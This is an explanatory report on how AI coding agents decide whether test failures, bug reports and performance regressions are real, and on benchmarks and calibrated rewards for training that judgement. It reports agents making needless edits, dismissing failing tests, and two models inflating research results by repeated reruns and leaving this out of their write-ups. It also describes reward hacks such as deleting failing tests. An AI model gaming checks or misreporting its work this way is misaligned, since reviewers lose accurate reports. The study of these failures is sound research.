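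**Finding the cause.** For each remaining alarm, FBDetect ranks the code and configuration changes that went live just before it, partly by how much of the increase each change could explain. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a function's share of processor time rises from 9% to 14%. A code change altered two related functions, and samples that include either one account for 4 of the 5 extra percentage points, so the change could explain 80% of the increase. FBDetect also compares the wording of the alarm with the description of each change, and looks for other metrics that moved at the same time.

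FBDetect reported 217 regressions on FrontFaaS in the month studied. Developers judged 70 of them, calling 49 real and 21 false, so 30% of the judged reports were false alarms. They marked another 123 as resolved without giving a verdict and took no action on the remaining 24. The share of false alarms among all 217 reports could be anywhere from 10% to 77%, depending on how many of the unjudged ones were false. Fifteen of the 21 known false alarms were cost shifts that the filter had missed. At the 30% rate, a FrontFaaS developer would still have to investigate a false alarm only about once every 13 years.

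Larger changes were not more likely to be real. The largest confirmed regression was 3.9%, while the largest false alarm was 15.1%, probably because moving code can shift a lot of resource use at once. Chen and colleagues also found that size hardly separates true change points from false ones, so an agent shouldn't treat a large change on a graph as strong evidence of a real regression.

Misses are harder to count. FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect detected two, but developers didn't act in time. For the third, nobody had connected the relevant metric to FBDetect, and the fourth didn't come from a code or configuration change. Across all of Meta's services, a three-year search found one incident that FBDetect's filters had wrongly dismissed as a cost shift. These figures are weak evidence about how often FBDetect misses small regressions, because people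 rarely notice those without such a tool.

Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with EGADS, an anomaly detector from Yahoo. When they limited EGADS to a false positive rate of 2%, it missed 84% of the real regressions, which shows that it can't replace FBDetect's filters. But the test could not reveal how many regressions FBDetect misses, because the regressions counted as real all came from FBDetect's own reports. A real regression that only EGADS found would have counted as a false alarm.

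FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and developers confirmed that the real cause was among the top three suggestions in 71 of those cases. Developers found the causes of only six more reports themselves. In a separate sample of 61 real regressions without a suggested cause, 28 had no single cause, most often because a new feature needed more processing. Diagnosis in such a case may end with a decision to accept the regression.

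### An agent that fixes confirmed regressions

In April 2026, Meta described AI Regression Solver, an AI agent that takes over after FBDetect has found a regression and its likely cause. Developers used to undo the responsible change, which slowed their work, or ignore the regression, which wasted computing power. The agent looks up the functions that got slower and the exact lines that changed. It then applies written advice from experienced engineers, such as to record a smaller sample of events if extra logging caused the regression. It writes a fix and sends it for review to the developer who made the original change.

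Meta reports that its AI tools can reduce about ten hours of investigation to about thirty minutes. It also says it has recovered hundreds of megawatts, but that figure covers the whole efficiency programme, which includes looking for improvements to code that hasn't regressed. Meta doesn't report how many of the agent's fixes developers accept, or how many were for false alarms.

FBDetect's statistical filters, rather than the language model, make the main decision about whether a signal deserves diagnosis, and mostly traditional methods find the cause. If the 2024 results still hold, the agent receives fairly reliable cases, since developers confirmed 71 of the 75 in which FBDetect named possible causes. The agent's success would therefore show that a model can help repair regressions that other tools have already confirmed, but not that it could have picked them out from millions of change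 points.

The reviewer is the last check against a false alarm. If running time has only moved from one function to another, the agent can still write working code that speeds up the second function, and the reviewer may approve it without noticing that the program as a whole had not slowed down.

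## How current AI agents err in both directions

Meta's repair agent starts from a regression that other tools have already confirmed. Most coding agents have to judge for themselves whether a bug report or a failure in one of their own tests means that anything needs fixing.

Suppose a customer reports that a shop's checkout rejects cards expiring in February. A colleague fixes the bug on Monday but forgets to close the report, and on Tuesday the shop's agent picks it up. The agent should try such a card, see that it works, and say that there is nothing left to fix.

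### Fixing bugs that are already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave code alone when it needs no changes. Their benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the correct fix before the agent started, but agents could still edit comments, documentation and tests without penalty.

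Although the project was ready to run and the fix was the latest commit in its history, the five models, which ran in four scaffolds, made needless edits in 35% to 65% of the tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues call this *action bias*. Giving the agent a test that showed the bug was gone helped only a little, raising the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone from 65.0% to 72.7%.

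The researchers' group, ETH SRI, published some of the agents' work logs. In one, GPT-5.4 mini changed how the web framework Django opens a PostgreSQL shell without first running any tests or checking the commit history. In another, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported bug, but then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist.

Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. In 26% of the runs that ended in a needless edit, Sonnet had explicitly recognised that the bug was already fixed. In 87% it fixed a similar problem that nobody had reported, and in 47% it made a change that had no effect on the program's behaviour. Sonnet checked the history in 64% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, against 31% of those with a needless edit, and it tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49% against 30%.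 These percentages are approximate, because when the researchers also labelled 50 runs by hand, they found that about a fifth of the model's labels were wrong and that it had missed a quarter of the behaviours they identified.

FixedBench counts edits and doesn't measure damage, so some of the "failures" may have been small improvements. But someone still has to review each edit, and any edit can introduce a regression.

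### What the instructions change

The researchers tried four versions of the instructions. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone:

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

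Asking the agent only to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Trying to reproduce the bug did help Sonnet 4.6 recognise that it was gone, in 79.5% of runs instead of 68.0%, but the model often edited the code anyway. With the last version, recognition rose only to 81.0%, yet Sonnet 4.6 made far fewer edits. The improvement came mainly from telling the agent that making no change was acceptable.

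ETH SRI also tested GPT-5.4 mini on a different set of 235 tasks. The model left the code alone in 24% of them when given only the report, 30% when asked to reproduce the bug first, and 77% when also allowed to change nothing. That permission helped a lot in both experiments, but the starting rates were very different, so the 35% to 65% range isn't a reliable estimate for other projects.

The permission didn't make the agents worse at fixing real bugs. On the original, unfixed versions of the tasks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.5% with it and 72.0% without it. GPT-5.4 mini solved 65.5% with it and 60.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

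More reasoning didn't help much either. Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, it left the code alone in 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of tasks, a trend that was not statistically significant. The main experiment also used the highest level and got 60.5%, so two measurements at the same level differed by more than the apparent gain from more reasoning.

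### Half-fixed bugs

An agent that changes nothing can also be wrong. In 150 further tasks, the researchers applied an incorrect patch by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, instead of the correct fix. The hidden tests still failed, so the agent should have edited the code. The next table compares how often each model made no edit in the two situations:

| Model and instructions | Bug fixed (correct) | Bug half-fixed (wrong) |
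|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, may change nothing | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, may change nothing | 88.5% | 93.6% |

In every row, the agent left the code alone at least as often when the bug was still there as when it was gone, so its decision to do nothing was no evidence that the fix was complete. The comparison is a little unfair because the half-fixed tasks are harder than average, as they include only bugs that GPT-5 nano couldn't solve. But the new instructions seem to have made the agents less willing to edit in general, without making them better at telling a finished fix from an unfinished one.

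The number of bugs solved fell much less than the number of edits. Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of the half-fixed bugs when given only the bug report and 6.0% when told it could leave the code unchanged, while GPT-5.4 mini went from 5.3% to 2.9%. Most of the edits that the new instructions prevented would have failed anyway. The incorrect patch lowered the solve rate more than the instructions did, since Sonnet solved 27.3% of the same bugs and GPT-5.4 mini solved 24.4% when they started from the original code. The patch probably had this effect because it often handled the example in the bug report but not other cases, so the agent tried the example, saw it work and stopped.

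At the shop, a partial fix might accept cards that expire in February of this year but still reject those that expire next February. A needless edit at least comes up for review, but if the agent reports that the bug is gone, a colleague will probably close the report, and the shop will go on losing orders until another customer complains.

### From stale reports to noisy tests

FixedBench is only indirect evidence about noise. A stale report describes a bug that someone has already fixed, and if the bug used to appear every time, one failed attempt to reproduce it shows that it is gone. A flaky test might pass once while the fault remains.

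The most successful instructions could therefore cause an agent to miss an intermittent fault. When a failure might be intermittent, the instructions should also specify how many times to try.

A bug report also comes from a person who believes something is wrong and wants it fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues compare action bias to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. When a test fails during an agent's own task, nobody is asking the agent to treat the failure as real, and the easiest way to finish is to ignore it.

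### Dismissing failing tests

Agents often ignore such failures. *FeatureArc*, from October 2026, covers newer models than FixedBench, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of its ten agents built 73 software features in stages, without seeing the tests that judged the result. In 367 stages, the agent finished with one of its own tests failing. The agents dismissed the failure in 321 of those stages, and only 23 of the dismissals (7%) followed a baseline run.

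It is harder to say how many of the dismissals were wrong. In 55% of the 367 stages, the new feature failed its hidden tests, but the agent's own test might have failed for a different reason. The agents' tests were also poor evidence in general. The published rates imply that about 15% of stages with a faulty feature ended with a failing test, compared with 13% of stages with a working one. A failing test therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by only about 1.2, which would have given an agent little reason to abandon its work. A baseline run would have given much better evidence.

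A passing test was just as uninformative, and this led to far more misses. By the same rates, about 920 faulty stages ended with a passing test and about 200 with a failing one. Many of the agents' tests checked for the wrong result. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet.

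These faults then stayed in the code. In 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents' main problem was therefore that they rarely noticed errors, though they were fairly good at repairing the ones they did notice.

Agents may also create noise for themselves. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) scanned tests in open-source projects for code patterns that can cause flakiness, and flagged agent-written tests about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones. Agents more often relied on values that can change from run to run (5.2% against 3.1%) and on files (4.4% against 3.5%). People more often wrote tests that wait for something to finish (1.9% against 1.4%). Code patterns only weakly predict flakiness, as the classifiers of flaky tests showed, so these figures suggest a risk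 but don't show that agent-written tests fail more often.

There is little direct evidence about how agents handle intermittent failures. *FeatureArc* doesn't separate flaky failures from repeatable ones, so it can't show whether agents dismiss noise more readily than real faults. FixedBench ignores changes to tests, so it wouldn't detect an agent weakening one. Meiklejohn, Meissner and Warne give more direct accounts, and in all three, agents facing unreliable tests made many edits that treated a symptom or had no effect. But each account covers only one project or programmer, so they don't show how often this happens.

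Overreacting to signals and dismissing real failures may have a common cause. ETH SRI suggests that models edit code that is already fixed because training rewarded them for producing patches, not for concluding that none was needed. Editing something lets an agent finish a bug-fixing task, and explaining away a failing test lets it finish building a feature. Neither study tested this explanation.

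### Filtering what agents take on and submit

If an agent can't judge when to act, a second model might act as a filter and judge for it. *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) introduced BouncerBench, a benchmark for such filters. In one part, the filter has to reject bug reports that are too vague to act on. Software developers had judged 38% of the 1,699 reports too vague. In the other, it has to reject incorrect patches, which made up 63% of 642 patches written by AI systems.

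| Filter | Vague reports rejected | Clear reports rejected | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 0.6% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.9% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 26.8% | 5.4% | 46.2% | 13.1% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 21.5% | 4.0% | 61.0% | 16.9% |

Most of these filters accepted nearly everything. Codex, a coding agent, was the best judge of patches, probably because it could look up the surrounding code. It looked up code for 39% of the patches but only 2% of the reports, and on reports it did slightly worse than o4-mini alone. It could read files but not run tests, so it had to judge each patch without measuring anything.

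Mathews and Nagappan then combined the best filter for reports with the best one for patches. Together, the filters cut the number of patches a developer would receive from 642, of which 405 (63%) are wrong, to 333, of which 142 (43%) are wrong. But they also removed 46 of the 237 correct patches. Since they saved 309 reviews, they are worth using only if a correct patch is worth less than about 6.7 reviews, or $134 at $20 a review. A patch that repairs a broken checkout is worth far more than that to the shop. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well make better filters.

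Google tested a similar pair of filters on its own repair agent. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had the agent try to fix each of 174 human-reported bugs 20 times. A patch counted as successful if it passed a hidden test for the bug.

The first filter gives a small language model the bug report and a short list of guidelines, such as checking whether the report identifies the faulty code. The model estimates the probability that the agent will succeed, and the filter drops the bug if the estimate is below 50%.

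The second filter checks each finished patch. It runs the tests closest to the changed files, and rejects any attempt in which the last test the agent ran had failed. A language model then reads the report and the original code and describes what a correct fix should do, and a second call to the model judges the patch against that description. The description made a large difference. Without it, the judge accepted 64% of the bad patches that had reached it, compared with 28% with it. The filter can also use the judge's confidence to keep only the most promising patches:

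| Filters applied | Bugs left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter | 39 | 21% |
| Bug filter, patches judged correct | 33 | 29% |
| Bug filter, top quarter of patches by confidence | 25 | 35% |
| Bug filter, top tenth of patches by confidence | 12 | 53% |

At the strictest setting, about half of the patches that a developer sees are correct, compared with one in nine without filters. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 bugs. The filters also discard many bugs that the agent can fix. It fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but the published rates imply that the first filter kept only 17 of these. A company could accept that loss if developers still handle the bugs that the filter drops, but any dropped bug that nobody looks at again becomes a miss.

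Google's filter treats the last failing test as a real failure, whatever the agent thinks of it. The agents in *FeatureArc* did the opposite. The filter's rule prevents an agent from explaining away a real failure, but it can also make the filter discard a correct patch because of one chance failure at the end. Rerunning the test before rejecting the patch would avoid most of these mistakes.

The patch filter was least useful for data races between threads, one of the main sources of intermittent failures. Data races made up 17 of the 50 bugs that automated tools had found, and on these each version of the filter did slightly worse than a test that reproduced the bug. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch can stop a race and pass the judge by making threads wait for one another, but that the wait may be longer than a developer would accept.

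Neither project's first filter checks whether the bug is real. Mathews and Nagappan reject vague reports. Cambronero and colleagues assume every bug needs a code change and drop those the agent would probably fail to fix. A clear report of a bug that someone had already fixed would pass both filters. Only the patch filters could stop the needless edit, and they run after the agent has done the work.

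### Chance results in agents' reports

Agents can also mistake noise for an improvement, or present it as one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way to train language models. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from the paper's method. Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

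Both models reported better results than this. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance alone could make a useless method look good. This is the same error as scoring ten equally good versions of an agent's instructions and keeping the best score. Here, though, the models' records show they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye couldn't determine how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

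The experiment covered one research task, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. But both models knew that the reruns would inflate their scores, so better statistical knowledge wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

It also means a reviewer shouldn't rely on the score in an agent's report. If the shop's agent says a new version of checkout is 5 ms faster, the reviewer needs to know how many versions it tried and how many times it measured each. The scaffold should log every run automatically, so that the reviewer can look this up and the agent can't leave anything out. A fresh comparison of the old and new versions will then show how much of the 5 ms is real.

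## Training and testing the judgement

Epoch AI's models knew that their reruns inflated the scores, so teaching an agent more statistics may not change what it does. A more direct test of its judgement is to give it failures whose causes the testers already know and add up the losses from its decisions.

### Matched cases

The cases should look the same at first but have different causes. For example, the testers might build four copies of the shop. In each, someone has just edited the date parser, and the checkout test has failed once with the message "payment not completed".

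| Truth | What the testers planted | Runs with the edit | Baseline runs | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real regression | The edit misreads the test card's expiry date | Always fail | Nearly always pass | Diagnose |
| Noise | The simulated payment service is late in 2% of runs | Nearly always pass | Nearly always pass | Keep the edit |
| Intermittent regression | The edit adds a race that shows in half of runs | Fail half the time | Nearly always pass | Diagnose |
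| Fault in the measurement | The test's card expired yesterday | Always fail | Always fail | Keep the edit, repair the test |

The harmful and harmless edits should touch the same file and be about the same size, or the agent could learn to tell them apart without measuring anything. The agent sees the edit, the failure, the test's history and a price list, but not the cause. A rerun or baseline run might cost $1, a diagnosis $20 and a missed regression $1,000. The agent buys as many measurements as it likes, states the probability that the edit caused a regression, and then decides whether to diagnose the failure.

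To measure the flake rates, the testers have to run each test many times on sound code. If the measured rate is 2% after 1,000 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%. After 10,000 runs, the range narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%.

The benchmark also needs about 200 real regressions per agent to distinguish an agent that misses 10% of them from one that misses 20%, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates. If only 5% of the cases were real regressions, the benchmark would need about 4,000 cases. The testers can instead make half the cases real, tell the agent that 5% are, and weight the results to match the 5% rate. Each case then needs a fresh session so that the agent can't notice how often the failures turn out to be real.

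The full design is only a proposal, but researchers have built parts of it. FixedBench, for example, presents the same bug report with the bug unfixed, half-fixed and fixed.

### Incidents that never happened

The closest existing test is *FaulT-Bench*, a set of 200 network troubleshooting scenarios. Each scenario is a file, and the agent sees only the part with the user's ticket. The hidden parts contain the commands that create the fault, a check that the fault took effect, and the correct answer.

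The 72 scenarios with a healthy network are the most informative. When a ticket accurately described a real fault, all three agents averaged more than 0.9 out of 1, so the scores hardly distinguish them. These accurate-ticket scenarios also can't show whether an agent checks the ticket's claims, because an agent that believes them without checking also gets the right answer.

The researchers then rewrote the 72 false tickets in five ways without changing the networks. With the original tickets, the agents reported a fault in 17% of the runs they answered. This rose to 31% with vague, apologetic tickets, and making the vague tickets sound confident changed little (28%). In another pair of versions, removing the addresses and device names raised the rate from 35% to 47%. A false claim is apparently easier to reject if it contains something the agent can check. A benchmark for failing tests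 could vary the error message in the same way.

A test should also count the runs that never reach an answer. On the tickets without details, the agent based on Claude Code used up its 20 turns in 49% of runs and wrongly reported a fault in 74% of the rest. Of all its runs, about 38% ended in a false alarm, 13% in the correct answer and 49% in no answer. Leaving out the unfinished runs would hide how often the agent fails to answer, and treating them as "no fault" would give it credit for getting stuck.

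These results are noisy. In 8% of combinations of agent and scenario, the score changed by at least half the scale between repeated runs. The researchers averaged three passes through the benchmark, each taking about 59 hours and costing about $165.

*Causely* (2026), a study of a diagnosis product of that name, also tested four agents on a healthy system. Two never invented an incident, but OpenAI's Codex and one other agent did so 67% of the time. Codex blamed connection errors in a checkout log on the restart of another component 74 minutes earlier. With access to the product, which can report that there is no active cause, Codex's rate fell to 33% and the other agent's to zero. These rates could come from as few as three runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

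### Labels from reruns

The labels on planted faults are certain, but the faults may not resemble those that developers introduce. Labelling a real failure requires establishing its cause. Google does this automatically for a sample of its culprit finder's conclusions, as Henderson and colleagues describe.

If the culprit finder has blamed a change, the verifier reruns the test at the version where the failure first appeared, at the blamed change, and at the version just before the blamed change. The conclusion is wrong if the test ever passes at either of the first two, or never passes at the third. If the culprit finder has called the failure a flake, the verifier confirms this only if the test passes at least once at the version that failed.

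The number of reruns follows from the formula for a streak of failures. Google wants to be 99.999999% confident, so a streak on sound code may have a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. It also assumes a flake rate of at least 10%, even for tests that have never flaked. That gives

log(10⁻⁸)/log(0.1) = 8

reruns for each check. A test with a 20% flake rate needs 12, and one that fails half the time needs 27. This is too expensive to do for every conclusion, so Google verifies a random 1% and the first conclusion about each newly blamed change. That still produced 144,130 verified conclusions in 60 days.

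These labels are least reliable for intermittent regressions, because the verifier treats any pass as proof that the code is sound. A fault that appears in half of runs has only a 0.4% chance of appearing in eight runs in a row, so the verifier would almost always reject the change that caused it. Even a fault that appears in 95% of runs would appear in all eight reruns only 66% of the time. Among the shop's four cases, the intermittent regression would probably be labelled "noise".

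Time and environment cause different errors. The verifier checks for passes and failures in alternating order, then repeats the checks 17 hours later. It also treats a conclusion as unreliable if the old version, which used to pass, now fails. These checks can reveal a test that fails at the start of each month, but they don't determine its correct label. If the testers drop every such case, the remaining labels are more reliable, but the benchmark loses many of its examples of measurement faults.

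The verifier's 99.999999% confidence level also assumes independent reruns. The culprit finder relies on the same assumption and made far more errors than its settings implied, so the verifier's figure could be too optimistic as well.

The labels also don't show whether the product got worse. If an edit deliberately renames the "Pay" button and a test still looks for the old name, the test will fail every time. The verifier will correctly confirm that the edit broke the test, even though customers can still pay.

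The base rate in such a dataset depends on what the testers count. In Google's study, about 60% of test breakages were real, but only about a third of the ranges of suspect changes contained a real culprit. A benchmark should count incidents, because otherwise a single bad change that breaks hundreds of tests could dominate the results.

Testers can plant failures to cover cases that the verifier misses. Rafi and colleagues have published flaky and repaired versions of 1,115 tests, with logs of passing and failing runs and scripts that reproduce the failures. Some tests also come with a patch that makes the failure more frequent. The testers could use the flaky versions as known noise and add regressions to the repaired ones. They would need to change the code enough that a model can't reproduce the published fix from its training data.

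### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 50 of 1,000 signals are real regressions. The agent could call everything noise, diagnose everything, or first run a $1 check that flags 95% of real regressions and 5% of noise. With diagnosis at $20 and a miss at $1,000, the results are:

| Policy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything noise | 100% | 0% | 95% | $50,000 |
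| Diagnose everything | 0% | 100% | 5% | $20,000 |
| Diagnose what the check flags | 5% | 5% | 95% | $5,400 |
| Know the truth in advance | 0% | 0% | 100% | $1,000 |

The checks cost $1,000. They flag 95 signals on average, half of them real, and diagnosing all 95 costs $1,900. The 2.5 missed regressions cost another $2,500, which brings the total to $5,400. Calling everything noise would be exactly as accurate but would cost more than nine times as much.

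Mathews and Nagappan chose a different measure for BouncerBench so that a filter couldn't score well by rejecting everything. They calculate F1 separately for the cases to accept and the cases to reject, then average the two. On the shop's signals, the check would score 0.81, compared with 0.49 for calling everything noise and 0.05 for diagnosing everything. This measure is better than accuracy because it clearly ranks the check first. But it still ignores prices, so it ranks the $50,000 policy far above the $20,000 one.

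Total cost should therefore be the main score. The benchmark should also report the miss rate and false alarm rate separately, so that a company with different costs or a different base rate can calculate its own total.

Putting a price on each measurement also shows whether an agent knows which ones are worth paying for. Suppose it can repeat the check and the results are independent. Repeating it on the 95 flagged signals is pointless, because a signal that passes the second time still has a 5% chance of being real. That is above the 2% threshold for diagnosis ($20/$1,000), so the agent should diagnose it either way. Repeating the check on the 905 signals that passed costs $905, plus about $950 for the extra diagnoses, but it finds 2.4 of the 2.5 missed regressions. The net saving is $520, which an agent that reruns only failures would miss.

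### Scoring a stated probability

Total cost judges only the final decision, and an agent can make a good decision for a bad reason. To judge the probability behind it, the benchmark can use the *Brier score*, which dates from 1950 and first served to verify weather forecasts. It is the average of

(*q* − *y*)²

where *q* is the stated probability of a real regression and *y* is 1 if the regression was real and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better. Say that three of ten failures are real:

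| Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.57 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 30% for all ten | 0.21 |
| 80% for the three real ones, 10% for the rest | 0.02 |

An agent that gives all ten failures a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell real regressions from noise. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell them apart. A common alternative, the *expected calibration error*, groups answers by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual frequency. It measures only calibration, so this agent would get a perfect score of zero.

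If the true probability is *p*, the average Brier score for stating *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the agent does best by stating exactly what it believes. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln *q* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) when it doesn't.

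The Brier score gives little weight to differences between small probabilities, and the shop's threshold for diagnosis is a small probability. If a failure has a 5% chance of being real and the agent estimates 0%, its average score is only 0.0025 worse. But the agent will ignore the failure, which costs $50 on average instead of the $20 for a diagnosis. If the true probability is 40% and the agent estimates 90%, its average score is 0.25 worse, a hundred times the penalty, even though it should diagnose the failure at either probability.

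One remedy is to calculate the loss each stated probability would have led to at many bars and average the results. Giving all bars from 0% to 100% equal weight reproduces the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. The shop could give more weight to bars between, say, 0.5% and 10%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting to build rewards for training. Using this weighting to score decisions about failing tests is only a proposal.

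### Examples where inaction is right

Training can use the same cases as testing, as long as the testers reserve some projects for testing only. The simplest change would be to include more tasks that need no edit. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest rewarding verification as well as patches, but they did not train a model this way.

If 95% of the training signals are noise and each correct verdict is worth a point, an agent that always answers "noise" scores 0.95 points per signal on average and gains almost nothing by learning to measure. Even if half the signals were noise, the agent could still rely on accidental clues, for example if all the harmless failures came from one project. Each case that needs no action should therefore have a near-identical counterpart that does, as in FixedBench.

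### Making the agent pay for measurements

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The reward could be the negative of the total cost. An agent that pays for one rerun and then dismisses the failure would lose $1 if the failure was noise and $1,001 if it was real. An agent that pays for one rerun and then diagnoses the failure would lose $21 either way.

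With such a reward, an agent might delete the failing test, or choose to diagnose the failure and then report any cause that sounds plausible. The testers therefore have to set the label before the agent starts, store it where the agent can't access it, and give credit for a diagnosis only if the agent identifies the planted cause.

More subtly, training may produce a fixed habit. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a small model, Qwen3-8B, which had to write code to read a data file. The file's name hinted at its format. The model could use a test that revealed one detail of the format, or run its code and see whether it worked. Each test or code run reduced the final reward, and the researchers varied the size of one reduction relative to the other.

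After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always used a test before running any code, even when running code carried the smaller penalty. Ding and colleagues then trained it again, adding estimated probabilities for each format from a small separate model, and it adapted to the penalties. The average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, however, so the fixed habit had not lowered the reward much.

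The researchers also used a simpler game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The player can open a box to check it, which shrinks the prize, or commit to a guess. Given the probability for each box, the untrained model played the best strategy in 94% of games, compared with 23% without the probabilities. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody could find the best strategy without that information. When the researchers gave the model the probabilities but turned off its step-by-step reasoning, it played the best strategy in only 20% of games, so it needed both the probabilities and the reasoning.

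The shop could likewise put the checkout test's flake rate, the base rate and the prices into the agent's instructions instead of relying on training to teach them. Ding and colleagues' results make this promising, but their experiments covered file formats, quiz questions and boxes, not flaky tests.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no reason to admit doubt, because a lucky guess receives the same reward as an answer it knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. A correct answer with confidence *q* receives 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one receives −*q*².

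If the model has probability *p* of being right and says so, its average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This grows with *p*, so the model gains by being right more often as well as by being honest about its doubts.

On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy hardly changed (63.0% and 62.1%). On other kinds of questions, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training, 0.40 with no training and 0.21 with the new reward. A second model trained only to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.24. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

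The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier score counts double, the average reward for an honest answer becomes

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

which is negative when *p* is below one half. A model can then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns exactly zero. Tan and colleagues observed this in training. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, compared with a reward for correctness alone. Some answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On a set of mathematics problems accuracy dropped to almost nothing, although on another it barely changed. With the Brier score alone and no reward for being correct, it was close to zero everywhere.

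An agent that only states the probability that a regression is real can't use this trick, because the testers have already set whether it is real. But an agent that states the probability that its own diagnosis is correct could name an absurd cause, give it 0%, and get a perfect Brier score. For that question, the reward must also be higher when the diagnosis is correct.

Even a proper scoring rule can produce badly calibrated answers if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used a logarithmic score and several algorithms to train models to predict partly random events, such as the results of gene experiments. One popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

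That division makes the model overconfident. Suppose most of its answers are above 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the penalties vary widely, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the extra penalty for the most confident answers. If it does happen, the rewards are close together, so the division enlarges the extra reward for the most confident answers. In a simulation, GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%. In the gene experiments, the calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%.

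If an agent with this fault reports a 1% probability for every failure that is less than 50% likely to be real, all of those failures fall under the shop's 2% bar. The agent then dismisses even failures with a 40% chance of being real, which would be expensive for the shop. An accuracy test would not reveal the fault.

Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for this part. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, point out that when the correct labels are known, a model can train directly on a proper scoring rule. This has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the random variation from sampling answers. Their model sorts court documents, and they have so far published little about its accuracy on real ones. Planted failures have known labels, so the method should suit the final probability. But the labels don't show which reruns were worthwhile,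 so the agent would still need to learn that from the penalties it incurs.

### When costs or base rates change

An agent that learned to answer only "diagnose" or "dismiss" has one set of prices and one base rate built into its answers. A stated probability can be adjusted when either changes. Suppose the agent has learned from signals of which 5% are real, and says 3% for one failure and 90% for another. At a 2% bar, both deserve diagnosis:

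| Stated probability | If diagnosis costs $100 (10% bar) | If only 0.5% of signals are real (2% bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Dismiss | Becomes 0.3%, dismiss |
| 90% | Diagnose | Becomes 46%, diagnose |

For the new base rate, the shop multiplies the odds of a real regression by

(0.005/0.995) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.095

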